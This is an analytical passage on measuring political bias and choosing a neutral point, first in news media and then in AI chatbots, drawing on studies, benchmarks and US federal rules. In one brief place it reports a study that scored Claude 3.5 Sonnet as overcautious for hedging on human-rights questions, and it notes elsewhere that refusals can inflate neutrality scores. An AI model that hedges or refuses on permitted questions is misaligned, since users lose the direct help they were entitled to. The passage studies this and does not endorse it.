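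Groseclose and Milyo put the centrist American voter at 50.1 on their scale and scored every outlet to the left of that except the Washington Times and Fox News's *Special Report*, 18 of the 20 in all. The average New York Times article was about as liberal as the average speech by Joe Lieberman, a Democratic senator. The most liberal outlet was the Wall Street Journal, because the study counted only its news pages and not its famously conservative editorials.

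### How the choice of anchor affects the result

The figure of 50.1 is an average of House and Senate scores from 1995 to 1999, with corrections for small states and for the District of Columbia, which has no voting members. Groseclose and Milyo also tried the more liberal Congresses of 1975 to 1994, which gave a center of 54.0. The same 18 outlets were to the left of this center, but *Special Report* fell from the fifth most centrist outlet to the fifteenth. They add that, by world standards, many people would call Lieberman centrist or even right-leaning, and nearly all the outlets would be right of center.

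Nyhan (2012), in *Does the US Media Have a Liberal Bias?*, points out that an outlet would have to change whom it cites after every major congressional election to stay unbiased by this definition. Groseclose and Milyo accept that if most of the facts favor free trade but moderates in Congress are convinced it is harmful, an unbiased journalist, in their sense, must report more facts against free trade than for it. They say that their measure has nothing to do with accuracy, and they invite readers who dislike the word "bias" to substitute "slant".

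Individual politicians can also distort the anchor. The legislators who cited the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had an average score of 49.8, which would put the group slightly to the right of center. More than an eighth of the citations came from one Republican senator, Mitch McConnell, who shared the ACLU's opposition to a campaign finance bill. Without McConnell, the average is 55.9.

Nyhan's main objection is to the assumption that reporters and legislators choose whom to cite in the same way. A reporter who needs a tax rule explained may call the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a liberal group with respected budget analysts, and see no need for a conservative reply. A politician is more likely to be looking for support. Suppose that reporters cite Brookings 1.5 times as often as legislators with the same politics do, purely for its expertise. The equation above then gains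 a term:

$$\ln 2 = -1.9 + \ln 1.5 + 0.038c, \qquad \text{so } c \approx 58.$$

Ten points of the outlet's apparent lean would come from its taste for experts. The citation counts can't separate the two explanations.

Groseclose and Milyo had anticipated this. They added rough measures of a group's scholarly quality, such as whether its staff have titles like "fellow" or "economist", and the average outlet's score changed by less than three points. Nyhan replies that these measures put the Family Research Council, a Christian conservative group, in the same category as the RAND Corporation. The error could also make a newspaper look more conservative than it is. If the paper quotes university researchers in favor of gun control and the National Rifle Association against it, only the rifle association counts, because the researchers are not on the list of groups.

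Nyhan gives another example in which a balanced story counts as slanted. If a story about the treatment of prisoners quoted a Bush administration official and then Amnesty International for the other side, the method counted only Amnesty. The data for several newspapers covered less than a year, mostly after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the Wall Street Journal's surprising score was based on four months of 2002. That score also may not be stable. AllSides, a company that rates the bias of news outlets, lists scores from Groseclose's method that put the Journal's news section at 55.1 and the New York Times at 67.3, the opposite order from 2005.

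Groseclose and Milyo defend their results by noting that three of the four debate moderators in the 2004 presidential campaign came from the three outlets they had found most centrist. Both campaigns accepted these moderators, which seems unlikely if the outlets were far to one side. This evidence is useful because it doesn't come from the citation counts, although a campaign might accept a moderator for many reasons.

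### Partisan phrases

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, also used Congress as the reference point, but they compared phrases instead of think-tank citations, which let them score 433 daily newspapers by computer. They counted two- and three-word phrases in the 2005 Congressional Record, removed procedural and very common ones, and kept the 1,000 that best distinguished Republicans from Democrats.

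Next they scored each member of Congress by George W. Bush's share of the 2004 vote in the member's district or state. For each phrase $p$, they fitted a line relating this score to how often members used the phrase, with intercept $a_p$ and slope $b_p$. A positive slope means that members from more Republican areas used the phrase more. If $\tilde f_{pn}$ is the phrase's share of all the listed phrases in newspaper $n$, the newspaper's estimated position is

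$$\hat y_n = \frac{\sum_p b_p(\tilde f_{pn} - a_p)}{\sum_p b_p^2}.$$

A phrase with a slope of zero does not affect the newspaper's score. The other phrases move the score left or right, and the most partisan ones carry the most weight. The score estimates how Republican the newspaper's district would be if the newspaper were a member of Congress.

Gentzkow and Shapiro's best-known example is the federal tax on the property of people who have died. Republicans trained their members to call it the "death tax". In 2005, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, so "death tax" made up 89% of their uses of the two terms. Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times, a share of 15%. Based on the ratios Gentzkow and Shapiro give for two newspapers, the share was about 43% in the conservative Washington Times and 7% in the Washington Post.

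On this pair alone, the Post was further left than the Democrats. But "estate tax" is also the tax's legal name, and a reporter who always used legal names would get the same result. Other phrases on the list reflect what the parties talked about more than how they talked about it. "Rosa Parks" and "credit card" count as Democratic, while "natural gas" and "Grand Ole Opry" count as Republican. The researchers left out the Chicago Defender, a Black newspaper, because its score was more than 13 standard deviations from the mean. Much of that score came from the phrase "African American", which strongly predicts liberal views in Congress.

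The immigration phrases from 2005 show how such a list becomes outdated. "Illegal aliens" and "border security" count as Republican, but so does "temporary worker program", which was President Bush's plan at the time for letting in foreign workers. If the updated model recommended such a program, its score would move to the right.

The scores are also noisy. When Gentzkow and Shapiro applied their formula to members of Congress, whose scores they already knew, the correlation between the estimated and known scores was 0.61. Squaring that gives the share of the variation that the formula explained, 37%, so they estimate that about 63% of the variation among newspapers is noise as well. That much noise is tolerable in a study of hundreds of newspapers that each used the phrases about 13,000 times a year on average, but a chatbot's answer may contain only two or three of them.

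Gentzkow and Shapiro say that their phrase-based index compares newspapers with one another, not with a benchmark of unbiased reporting. Nyhan considers it a better starting point than citation counts. Groseclose later argued that the agreement between the two methods answers the objections to the citation method. Nyhan checked the six outlets that both methods had scored and found a correlation of 0.36. The correlation rises to 0.94 without the Wall Street Journal, which Groseclose thought the phrase method had mismeasured, but falls to −0.90 if the Washington Times is left out instead.

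### Counting the sides

A simpler approach is to measure how much coverage each side gets, without using politicians as a reference point. A broadcaster can time how long each party's candidates speak, and an evaluator can count the arguments for and against a position in a model's answer. Equal times or counts serve as the neutral point.

Groseclose and Milyo rejected counting positive and negative stories as a way to measure bias. A newspaper that ran equal numbers of stories calling the economy good and bad under President Clinton would count as balanced, but if the economy was better than average, the coverage would have made it look worse than it was. Groseclose and Milyo prefer the approach of John Lott and Kevin Hassett, who compared headlines about economic news with the official figures behind them. After allowing for those figures, nine of ten newspapers were more likely to run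 a negative headline under a Republican president.

*False balance* means giving a poorly supported claim as much space as a well-supported one. The standard reference is *Balance as Bias*, a 2004 study by Maxwell and Jules Boykoff. They sampled 636 articles about global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that it is entirely natural. Climate scientists were far from evenly divided, so giving both views equal attention misinformed readers.

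An evaluator can avoid this on questions of fact by scoring answers against the evidence. On a question of values, such as how many immigrants to admit, evidence can't determine how much space each side should get, so equal space is easier to defend. Even then, counting each side's arguments doesn't measure their strength. A model could give three strong arguments for admitting more people and three weak ones against.

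### The Washington Post's test of chatbots

In mid-2026 the Washington Post applied this kind of counting to six chatbots in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased? We tested them*. The test was meant to check whether the chatbots gave balanced responses on controversial political topics, according to *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026). The Post labeled each answer by whether it contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments or both.

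The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 presented only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. The left-only share was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 50% for Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers. The Post's 180 labels work out to 30 per model, so Claude and Grok differ by a single answer. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is far too large to be chance.

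The Post's instructions limited every answer to 30 words, about two short sentences. This may leave no room for the other side's case, even if the model would normally include it. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a rerun of the test that loosened the conditions one after another. With the Post's instructions in place, the results were similar to the originals.

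| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80% | 43% |
| Rerun without the word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Rerun without any of the instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Same, without fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

The other instructions, such as to use ninth-grade language and not to give "the essay" a title, look harmless. The author suspects the word "essay" mattered, because essays usually argue for one side, but the differences between these smaller variations were within the margin of error.

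The last row leaves out questions where the Post assigned a party a view that few of its members hold. One was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. The Post counted "yes" as the right-leaning position, though most Republicans would probably say no. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for conquest, saying that it could strengthen the economy. This helped its score for balance, though it looks a lot like false balance.

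The rerun kept a question if at least 30% of Democrats favored the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favored the right-leaning one. This filter is sensible, but it ties the result to current American opinion, and a different threshold would give a different percentage. The Post's conditions still have some value, because some people do ask for very short answers, and GPT-5.5 tends to drop the conservative case first when space is short. The 80% figure applies to those short answers and is a poor estimate of what most users see.

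How the answers are coded matters as much as how the questions are asked. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a model might always mention both sides and then always recommend the left-wing policy. The author therefore had AI graders score the answers again by stricter rules. Under the original rule, 16% of GPT-5.5's answers to the remaining questions were left-only. The graders found some preference for the left-leaning arguments in 73%. When they judged the overall lean, they rated 67% at least somewhat left of center, but only 11% solidly left. For Claude, 30% showed some leftward preference and 16% were center-left overall. These figures could all be correct, since each describes a different property of the same text.

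### Balancing the raters

The people who apply a coding rule may have political leanings of their own. Even counting citations takes some judgment, so Groseclose and Milyo asked their research assistants whether they preferred Al Gore or George W. Bush, and had each candidate's supporters code about half of the data. AllSides draws on Groseclose's scores and also uses panels that mix people from the left, center and right.

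Giving liberal and conservative raters equal weight can change which way an article appears to lean. Suppose eight liberals and two conservatives rate an article about the border on a scale where negative numbers mean left and positive numbers mean right. Each liberal gives it +1 and each conservative gives it −2, since readers often see bias against their own side. The plain average is +0.4, or slightly right-wing. If each group counts equally, the average is −0.5, or slightly left-wing.

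Giving the two groups equal weight stops the larger one from deciding the result by numbers alone, but it also defines the center as the midpoint between two groups that someone has picked. A panel of American liberals and conservatives can tell an evaluator where a text stands in American politics, but it would be poorly suited to judging an answer about Catalan independence.

### When AI graders agree with each other

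Evaluators now give much of this work to AI models, and they often report how well the graders agree. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol matched the Post on 178 of its 180 labels. The model can therefore apply the Post's rule as people applied it, including to the question about conquest, but the match is no evidence that the rule was a good one.

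The same problem arises when graders agree. Comparing graders, like comparing polling firms, shows how they differ but not a lean they all share. If three graders score a balanced text at 15, 15 and 16, they agree almost perfectly and are all wrong by about 15 points. AI graders have more sources of shared error than polling firms, because they learned from much of the same text and usually work from the same instructions.

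*PoliticsBench* includes a rare direct check of its AI judges. The researchers chose three to cover a political range: Grok 4.1 as the rightmost, GPT-4.1 mini as the leftmost and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in between. On the benchmark's scale, where positive scores are liberal, the judges gave a clearly left-leaning answer an average of +50.1, a clearly right-leaning answer −62.3 and a balanced answer +15.5. Their scores for the balanced answer varied little, with a standard deviation of 1.59. Agreement across the benchmark was also high, between 0.84 and 0.91 on a measure where 1 is perfect.

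It would be natural to conclude that all three judges lean in the same direction, but the scoring rules offer another explanation. The judges rate ten traits from 0 to 20. The benchmark converts each rating to a scale from −10 to +10, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. "Nuanced pragmatism", which includes balancing competing values, has a weight of +0.875 and therefore counts as left-wing. "Moral certainty" has a weight of −1 and counts as right-wing. Now take a balanced answer that gets 18 for nuance, 3 for certainty and the midpoint of 10 for everything else. Its score is

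$$0.875 \times 8 + (-1) \times (-7) = 14.$$

A judge with no political lean could produce most of the shift just by following the rules. Any model that carefully sets out both sides would be shifted to the left in the same way.

Subtracting 15.5 to correct for the shift would lower Claude's score on the benchmark from about 25 to about 9. But the midpoint between the left-leaning and right-leaning controls is −6.1, and using that as the center would raise Claude's score to about 31. With only one control of each kind, there is no good way to choose between the two corrections.

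A better check would use many pairs of mirrored texts, such as one case for higher immigration and one for lower, of equal length, tone and strength. If a grader has no lean, its scores for each pair should average zero. Writing true mirror images is hard, as survey researchers found with "forbid" and "allow", but errors in individual pairs matter less when there are many pairs. *PoliticsBench* also suggests swapping the ends of the scale, to see whether judges tend to give positive scores whichever side is positive.

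### Putting a definition of neutrality in the prompt

An evaluator can tell graders what counts as neutral instead of leaving them to decide. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) did this in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, which compares Wikipedia with Grokipedia, the encyclopedia xAI generates with Grok. They collected both encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians from 145 countries. Four AI judges (Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5) rated each article from −2, strongly biased against the politician, to +2, strongly biased in favor.

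The prompt defined a neutral text as one that presents all significant viewpoints "fairly and proportionally", avoids taking sides, separates facts from opinions and keeps an impartial tone, among other things. Readers can at least see this definition and argue with it. They might ask what the viewpoints should be proportional to, or object that a definition taken from Wikipedia's own neutrality policy could favor Wikipedia.

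The researchers tested that objection by removing the definition and rerating 100 pairs of articles. The judges gave the same label 86% of the time. This is reassuring, but the shorter prompt still described a "fully neutral" article as one with balanced treatment of controversies and a neutral tone. The judges' training data probably also included a lot of Wikipedia, and they may have learned from it what a neutral encyclopedia article sounds like.

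The judges differed in strictness even though they shared a definition. DeepSeek called 87% of the articles neutral and Claude only 25%, and all four judges gave the same label to just 24% of them. Yet every judge found more bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia on average, including Grok, which had the smallest gap. Vlahos and colleagues infer from Grok's ratings that the patterns come from the articles and not from biased raters. Grok's ratings are evidence against it favoring its own writing, but they can't rule out a bias shared by all four judges, and no human raters checked the results.

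The study's design protects against biased judging better than the agreement does. The judges decided only whether an article favored its subject, not whether it was left-wing or right-wing. The researchers took each politician's ideology from a separate dataset in which experts had scored political parties, then compared the two encyclopedias' articles about the same politician. If a judge is partial to a senator and rates both articles too high by the same amount, the error cancels out when one rating is subtracted from the other. A judge's reaction to something about one encyclopedia, such as its writing style, would not cancel out.

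Measured this way, Grokipedia was more favorable than Wikipedia to politicians from economically right-wing parties, and the gap grew by 0.23 points on the five-point scale for each standard deviation further right. Wikipedia was more favorable to politicians from parties that support LGBT equality, by 0.17 points per standard deviation. These differences don't show which encyclopedia is closer to neutral, so the researchers also looked at each one's ratings separately. Economic ideology affected the ratings of Grokipedia's articles but barely affected those of Wikipedia's. However, a judge's bias cancels out only when the two encyclopedias are compared, so it can distort these separate ratings.

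The same comparison would work for the immigration update. One grader can score the old and new models' answers to the same questions without knowing which model wrote each answer. A constant lean in the grader would then distort only claims about how close either model is to the center.

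## Measuring distance from a neutral point

Suppose an evaluator puts a large sample of users' immigration questions to the updated model and codes the answers from −2, for strongly favoring more immigration, to +2, for strongly favoring less. The average comes to +0.4. Before calling this a lean to the right, the evaluator needs a neutral point to compare it with. If $x_i$ is the model's position on issue $i$ and $m_i$ is the neutral point for that issue, the signed and unsigned distances from neutral over $n$ issues are

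$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - m_i) \qquad \text{and} \qquad U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_i - m_i|.$$

Evaluators often set every neutral point $m_i$ to zero without giving a reason. The updated model is 0.4 points to the right of a neutral point of 0, but 0.6 points to the left of a neutral point of 1.

The choice of neutral point matters less for signed comparisons between two models, because it cancels when the evaluator subtracts one distance from the other. But it can reverse a ranking based on unsigned distance. If one model is at 0 and another at 1, the first is closer to a neutral point of 0.2 and the second is closer to one of 0.8. Two evaluators can therefore agree on the order of the models from left to right but disagree about which is more neutral.

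An evaluator who can't justify a single neutral point can use a range, as Timoneda did with 4 to 6 for abortion. The distance of a position $x$ from a range $[a, b]$ is $\max(a - x,\ 0,\ x - b)$, so every position inside the range counts as neutral.

### What each neutral point assumes

The zero of a questionnaire is the easiest neutral point to use, but it depends on who wrote the statements. Suppose a questionnaire has ten left-wing and ten right-wing statements. If its author replaces "The country should check who crosses its borders" with "The country should end all immigration", many respondents will agree with one fewer right-wing statement. Their scores will move to the left although their views have not changed. The two sets of statements therefore have to be equally extreme as well as equal in number.

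Faulborn and colleagues count a model as neutral, with a score of zero, when it supports left-wing and right-wing statements to the same degree. They reason that an ideology is a consistent set of ideas, so a model that argues for both sides has no position on a left-right scale. On this measure, none of the 11 models they tested was clearly on the right, GPT-4 was close to zero, and GPT-3.5 was well to the left.

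Two of the researchers labeled each statement as left-wing or right-wing. They agreed fairly well (0.77, where 1 is perfect), but the neutral point still depends on their labels. It also depends on how hard each statement is to reject. GPT-3.5 agreed that people who refuse available work should not expect support from society, and also that the government should do more to provide for everyone. Plenty of voters would agree with both. The first statement came from the Political Compass and the second from the World Values Survey. The 11 models ranked in different orders on the two questionnaires, with a rank correlation of 0.71 on economic issues and 0.60 on cultural ones.

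Another option is the median of public opinion. In Gallup's June 2026 poll, the median American adult wanted immigration to stay at its present level, whereas in 2024 the median adult wanted it to decrease. A model that argued for the present level in both years would have been to the left of the neutral point in 2024 and at the neutral point in 2026.

The median also depends on whose opinions count. Adults, voters and a chatbot's users can all have different medians, and so can two countries. In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared language models with respondents to American opinion polls. The models they tested are now obsolete, but an evaluator could repeat the comparison with current models and new polls.

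The middle of the political parties' positions can be found for many more questions than the middle of public opinion, since parliaments vote on thousands of proposals that pollsters never ask about. Using it assumes that the parties cover the range of informed opinion, which is doubtful where the voting system keeps small parties out. The evaluator also has to decide whether to count each party once or in proportion to its seats.

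If a question is partly factual, evaluators can use expert consensus as the neutral point for the factual part. Suppose the best studies find that a certain rise in immigration raises local rents by 1% to 3%. A model that answers 5% is two percentage points above that range, whatever its political slant. But if the evaluator also treats the experts' policy recommendations as neutral, the neutral point will include the experts' values.

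An evaluator could also define the neutral answer as the one that opposed groups approve of equally, which requires asking them.

### A model between two neutral points

These choices change the result in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, a study of Swedish politics by Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026). In the weeks before the September 2026 parliamentary election, they tested six models on 97 policy proposals from three popular voting advice websites, which match users with parties by comparing their answers, and on ten proposals of their own.

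They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as a tweet, a policy brief or a letter to the editor. The tasks came from the benchmark *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026), which drew them from real user requests. Each combination had three versions, which either only named the proposal, called it a good idea or called it a bad idea. That made 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 in total. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded each text from +2, if it contained only arguments for the proposal, to −2, if it contained only arguments against. Neutral or ambivalent texts got 0. The researchers had not finished checking a sample of the grades by hand when they published their results.

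One proposal was that Sweden should introduce a third legal gender. In response to the neutral version, xAI's Grok 4.3 wrote 11 texts that were only for the proposal, one mostly for, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 only against. It also refused three times. The researchers left out the refusals and averaged the rest:

$$\frac{2(11) + 1 - 17 - 2(20)}{74} \approx -0.46.$$

The voting advice websites had already placed the eight parties in parliament on nearly the same scale. The Left Party, the Greens and the Center Party were at +2, and the Liberals were at −1. The Social Democrats, the Moderates, the Christian Democrats and the Sweden Democrats were at −2. These positions yield three neutral points besides the zero of the scale. In the table, a positive distance means the models were on the socially progressive side.

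| Neutral point | Value | Grok's distance | Average distance of the other five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero of the scale | 0 | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Average of the eight parties | −0.38 | −0.08 | +1.20 |
| Median of the eight parties | −1.50 | +1.04 | +2.33 |
| Party of the median member of parliament | −2.00 | +1.54 | +2.83 |

The median member in the last row belonged to one of the four parties at −2, because those parties held about three quarters of the seats in the outgoing parliament.

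Grok was therefore on the conservative side of the scale's zero but well to the progressive side of the median party. Both results are correct, so "Grok leans right on gender" is incomplete unless it names the neutral point. The other five models were on the progressive side of all four neutral points, so the direction of their lean doesn't depend on which one is used.

However, agreement bias may account for part of these scores. No model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals when the prompt was neutral. One of the researchers' examples of a neutral prompt asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which most human writers would take as a request to argue in favor.

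A second proposal makes a rough correction possible. It was to repeal Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, so agreement with it was the conservative answer. Grok scored +1.92 on this proposal and the other models averaged +0.79. The other five therefore tended to support both a third legal gender and the repeal of the existing reform. Treating the two proposals as a statement and its reversed version, the other models' progressive position $t$ and agreement bias $b$ are

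$$t = \frac{0.83 - 0.79}{2} = 0.02 \qquad \text{and} \qquad b = \frac{0.83 + 0.79}{2} = 0.81.$$

For Grok, the same calculation gives a position of −1.19 and an agreement bias of 0.73. These figures are only approximate because the proposals are not true mirror images. They suggest that all six models had a similar tendency to argue for whatever proposal they received, and that Grok differed from the others on gender. The corrected position of the other five is almost exactly zero. Grok's is still between zero and the median party, so the direction of its lean still depends on which of those two points is treated as neutral.

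### Comparing models with parties and parliaments

Bruinsma and colleagues also measured the average unsigned distance between each model and each party on the 97 proposals for which they had party positions. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, at distances from 1.45 to 1.52, but Grok was practically as close to the center-right Moderates. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found that no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. Bruinsma concluded that the models often end up toward the middle of Swedish politics, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026).

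These distances are weak evidence for that conclusion because of how the scale works. The parties' positions are always −2, −1, +1 or +2, with no zero. If a model wrote a perfectly balanced text every time, its distance from a party would be

$$\frac{1}{97}\sum_{i=1}^{97}|0 - p_i|,$$

where $p_i$ is the party's position on proposal $i$. This is just the average strength of the party's opinions, so the balanced model would be closest to whichever party held the mildest opinions, whether that party was on the left or the right. OpenAI's model came fairly close to this case. At least half of its texts were neutral on 77 of the 107 proposals, compared with nine proposals for Grok.

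Scores on individual proposals show differences between models that are not visible in the overall average. Grok scored +1.22 on making health and school staff report undocumented migrants, while the other models averaged −0.03. On life sentences for teenagers, Grok scored +1.07 and the others averaged +0.36. Averaged over all proposals, which cover topics from wolf hunting to dental care, Grok's distance from the Social Democrats is 1.49, within the range of the other five models.

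Researchers can use voting records to compare models' positions with actual decisions. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, collected 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from Norway's and 2,480 from Spain's. They removed the introductions, which often contain persuasive language, and had each model vote for or against the rest. The models were small or old by current standards, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and several open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

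To turn votes into positions, the researchers used the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate European parties on economics, from left to right, and on culture, from green and libertarian to traditional and nationalist. They fitted a formula that predicts a party's two ratings from its votes, then applied it to the models' votes. When they tested the formula by leaving out one party at a time, it explained between 81% and 97% of the variation in the ratings.

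In the Netherlands, the models' economic scores were roughly 4 to 6. That range includes the survey scale's midpoint of 5, but Chen and colleagues call it center-left because they compare the models with parties, and the parties in that range are center-left. On culture, the models scored about 5 or 6, close to the Christian Democrats, while the progressive parties scored 1 or 2. In Norway, the models were closer to the left-wing parties on both scales. In Spain, they were between the moderate left and the center.

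The researchers also counted how often each model voted the same way as each party. In all three countries, agreement was highest with left-wing parties and lowest with the far right. For the Netherlands, this is hard to reconcile with the models' moderate scores on culture. One reason may be that motions usually call for government action. A model that tends to vote yes will agree most with the parties that vote yes most often, whatever their politics. A model that voted at random would agree with every party about half the time, which could easily look like moderation. Rewording the prompt changed some of the smaller models' votes but not the overall pattern.

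Danish voters use candidate tests to find politicians who match their views. In a Danish study from early 2026, Stephanie Brandl and colleagues gave statements from these tests to models from six families, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*, all of the models were at the center or left of center, near the Social Democrats and the green party The Alternative.

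The researchers then created fictional voters from real candidates' answers and asked the models which party each voter should choose. The models recommended three parties far too often: the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance. Some models never ranked the Conservatives, the center-right Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first. A left-right average could make these recommendations look balanced, since the favored parties come from the left, center and right. A better neutral point would be the party of the candidate who supplied the answers.

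Both the Danish and the Swedish researchers found models close to the Social Democrats. In their headlines, the Danish university called chatbots biased, while the Swedish university placed most of them in the middle ground. The two studies' methods differed too much for a direct comparison, but part of the disagreement comes from what each team expected of a neutral chatbot. Brandl's team objected to any pattern of favoring some parties over others, whereas Bruinsma's team looked for a clear preference for one party.

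### What a score of zero can hide

Four models could respond differently to the question "Should the country admit fewer immigrants?" and each be neutral by some measure. The first refuses to answer, the second sets out both sides, the third argues for the present level, and the fourth argues for fewer immigrants in half of its conversations and for more in the other half. Only the second, or perhaps the third, would serve a user well who wants help thinking the question through.

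If an evaluator codes refusals as neutral, a model can get a perfect score by refusing everything. Bruinsma and colleagues left refusals out, so a model that refused 70 of the 77 writing tasks on a proposal and supported it in the other seven would score +2, the same as a model that supported it all 77 times. This hardly mattered in their data, because only 0.9% of the texts were refusals. An evaluator can avoid both problems by reporting the shares of refusals, neutral answers and answers on each side alongside the average.

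Averaging over issues can also hide strong positions on opposite sides. Suppose a model argues strongly for open borders, at −2, and for abolishing most taxes, at +2. With a neutral point of zero on both issues, its average signed distance is 0 and its average unsigned distance is 2. Few voters would call this model moderate. Positions can also cancel out on a single issue if the model changes sides depending on the wording of the prompt. Faulborn and colleagues tested some models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and these averaged around zero. But one of them, from Meta's Llama 2 family, was moderately left-wing when asked for its opinion and far to the right when told "please respond".

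Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Western Politics*, provide an extreme case. They showed six models pairs of sentences that differed only in the party or politician named, and asked which sentence was more plausible. In comparisons between American parties, the models chose the Democrats for 600 positive sentences and 43 negative ones, and the Republicans for 48 positive and 580 negative. The two parties together received 648 positive choices and 623 negative ones, which looks balanced. The paper's tables show GPT-4o with exactly 50% positive and 50% negative associations, although its positive choices all went to Democrats and its negative ones to Republicans. The even split probably reflects the design, which used equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, and it doesn't show which party the positive choices favored.

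### Is neutrality itself a political position?

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) presents a deeper objection that applies even to a model that is balanced on every issue. Moderate views are also political, so no position between left and right is free of politics. Staying out of a dispute isn't neutral either, because it tends to help whichever side is already stronger. If a large country is taking land from a small one, bystanders who do nothing make the large country's task easier. Neutrality also rests on values, such as tolerance and civility, that some people reject.

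Some version of this objection applies to every neutral point in this section. Using the median of public opinion makes today's majority the standard. A century and a half ago, a model that supported votes for women would have been far from the median in most countries. Using the midpoint between the parties favors whatever the existing parties agree on. Even stating a fact can tilt an answer toward the status quo. Fisher and colleagues imagine a user who asks how much of a budget should go to schools. A model that avoids the question by reporting the current share may seem to endorse that share.

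They also doubt that anyone can verify neutrality, because that would require knowing either how an answer will affect people or what the developer intended.

They reply to these problems with an idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality can be a matter of degree. A developer who can't reach full neutrality can still get closer to it, and they describe eight ways to try. Four concern a single answer. A model can refuse, answer a related question instead, present all reasonable viewpoints, or take a side and label the answer as biased. Three concern a whole system. Developers can make it treat every user alike, make it reflect each user's own politics, or publish an account of its biases. The eighth is to have many models with different leanings, so users can choose among them.

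Refusing to answer is safe and easy to understand but unhelpful, and it becomes a bias of its own if the model refuses one side more often. Presenting every reasonable viewpoint is more useful, but somebody has to decide what is reasonable, and the answers get long. Reflecting users' politics gives people what they want but may entrench their existing beliefs. Reflection would also score well on a signed average, because a model that always agreed with the user would average zero if equal numbers of users were left-wing and right-wing.

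The eight approaches approximate more than one ideal, since a model can't both treat all users alike and mirror each user's politics. Raz's reply also needs a neutral point, because "closer" has to mean closer to something. It works best where the candidate neutral points all lie in the same direction from the model. On a third legal gender, the four neutral points in the Swedish example run from −2 to 0. A model that moves from +1.6 to +0.8 gets closer to all of them, so its developer can claim progress without deciding which one is right. If Grok moved from −0.46 to −1, it would get closer to the median party but further from the scale's zero, so whether it became more neutral would depend on which of the two counts as neutral. Approximation can therefore help rule out extreme positions, but it can't settle disputes within the range of the candidate points.

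Fisher and colleagues ran a small test of their approach on models that companies have since replaced. For 150 political opinion questions, each in 20 phrasings, they wanted answers that gave several viewpoints. GPT-4o did this 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in about 21% of its answers. For 48 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, they wanted direct answers and counted giving several viewpoints as excessive caution. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this in 69% of its answers. The researchers chose the target for each kind of question, so they had to decide that human rights are not a contested dimension before scoring the answers.

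They suggest replacing a single neutrality score with a "political nutrition label" that shows a system's leanings separately, for example on economic and social issues, with different labels for different countries. The label could also list a model's distance from several neutral points, as the Swedish table does. Readers could then use the reference point they find most reasonable, though a company would probably quote the smallest distance when advertising its chatbot.

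### The US government's neutrality rules

The US government requires the language models it buys to be neutral. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that President Trump signed on July 23, does not apply to the private market. It allows federal agencies to buy only models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

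The second principle forbids developers to intentionally encode partisan judgments unless the user's prompt calls for them or the user can readily see them. It does not define a neutral point. Vendors can meet the requirement to be open about such judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations. A model with a strong accidental lean might therefore comply, and so might one with a deliberate lean that its developer had disclosed. Both models could be the same measured distance from neutral, and that measurement would not show whether anyone intended the lean. Fisher and colleagues point out that intentions are hard to establish.

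The order names only one dogma, DEI, and describes it as including concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Whether unconscious bias affects hiring is at least partly an empirical question. A model that reported evidence that it does might satisfy the first principle but still seem to violate the second.

The guidance that followed in December 2025 is less pointed. It came from Russell Vought, who directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies. His memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". It uses the word "woke" only in the title of the order, as Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) noted, and reads more like rules for high-risk contracts.

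At a minimum, agencies must ask a vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, usually called a model card or system card
- resources that help people use the model properly
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

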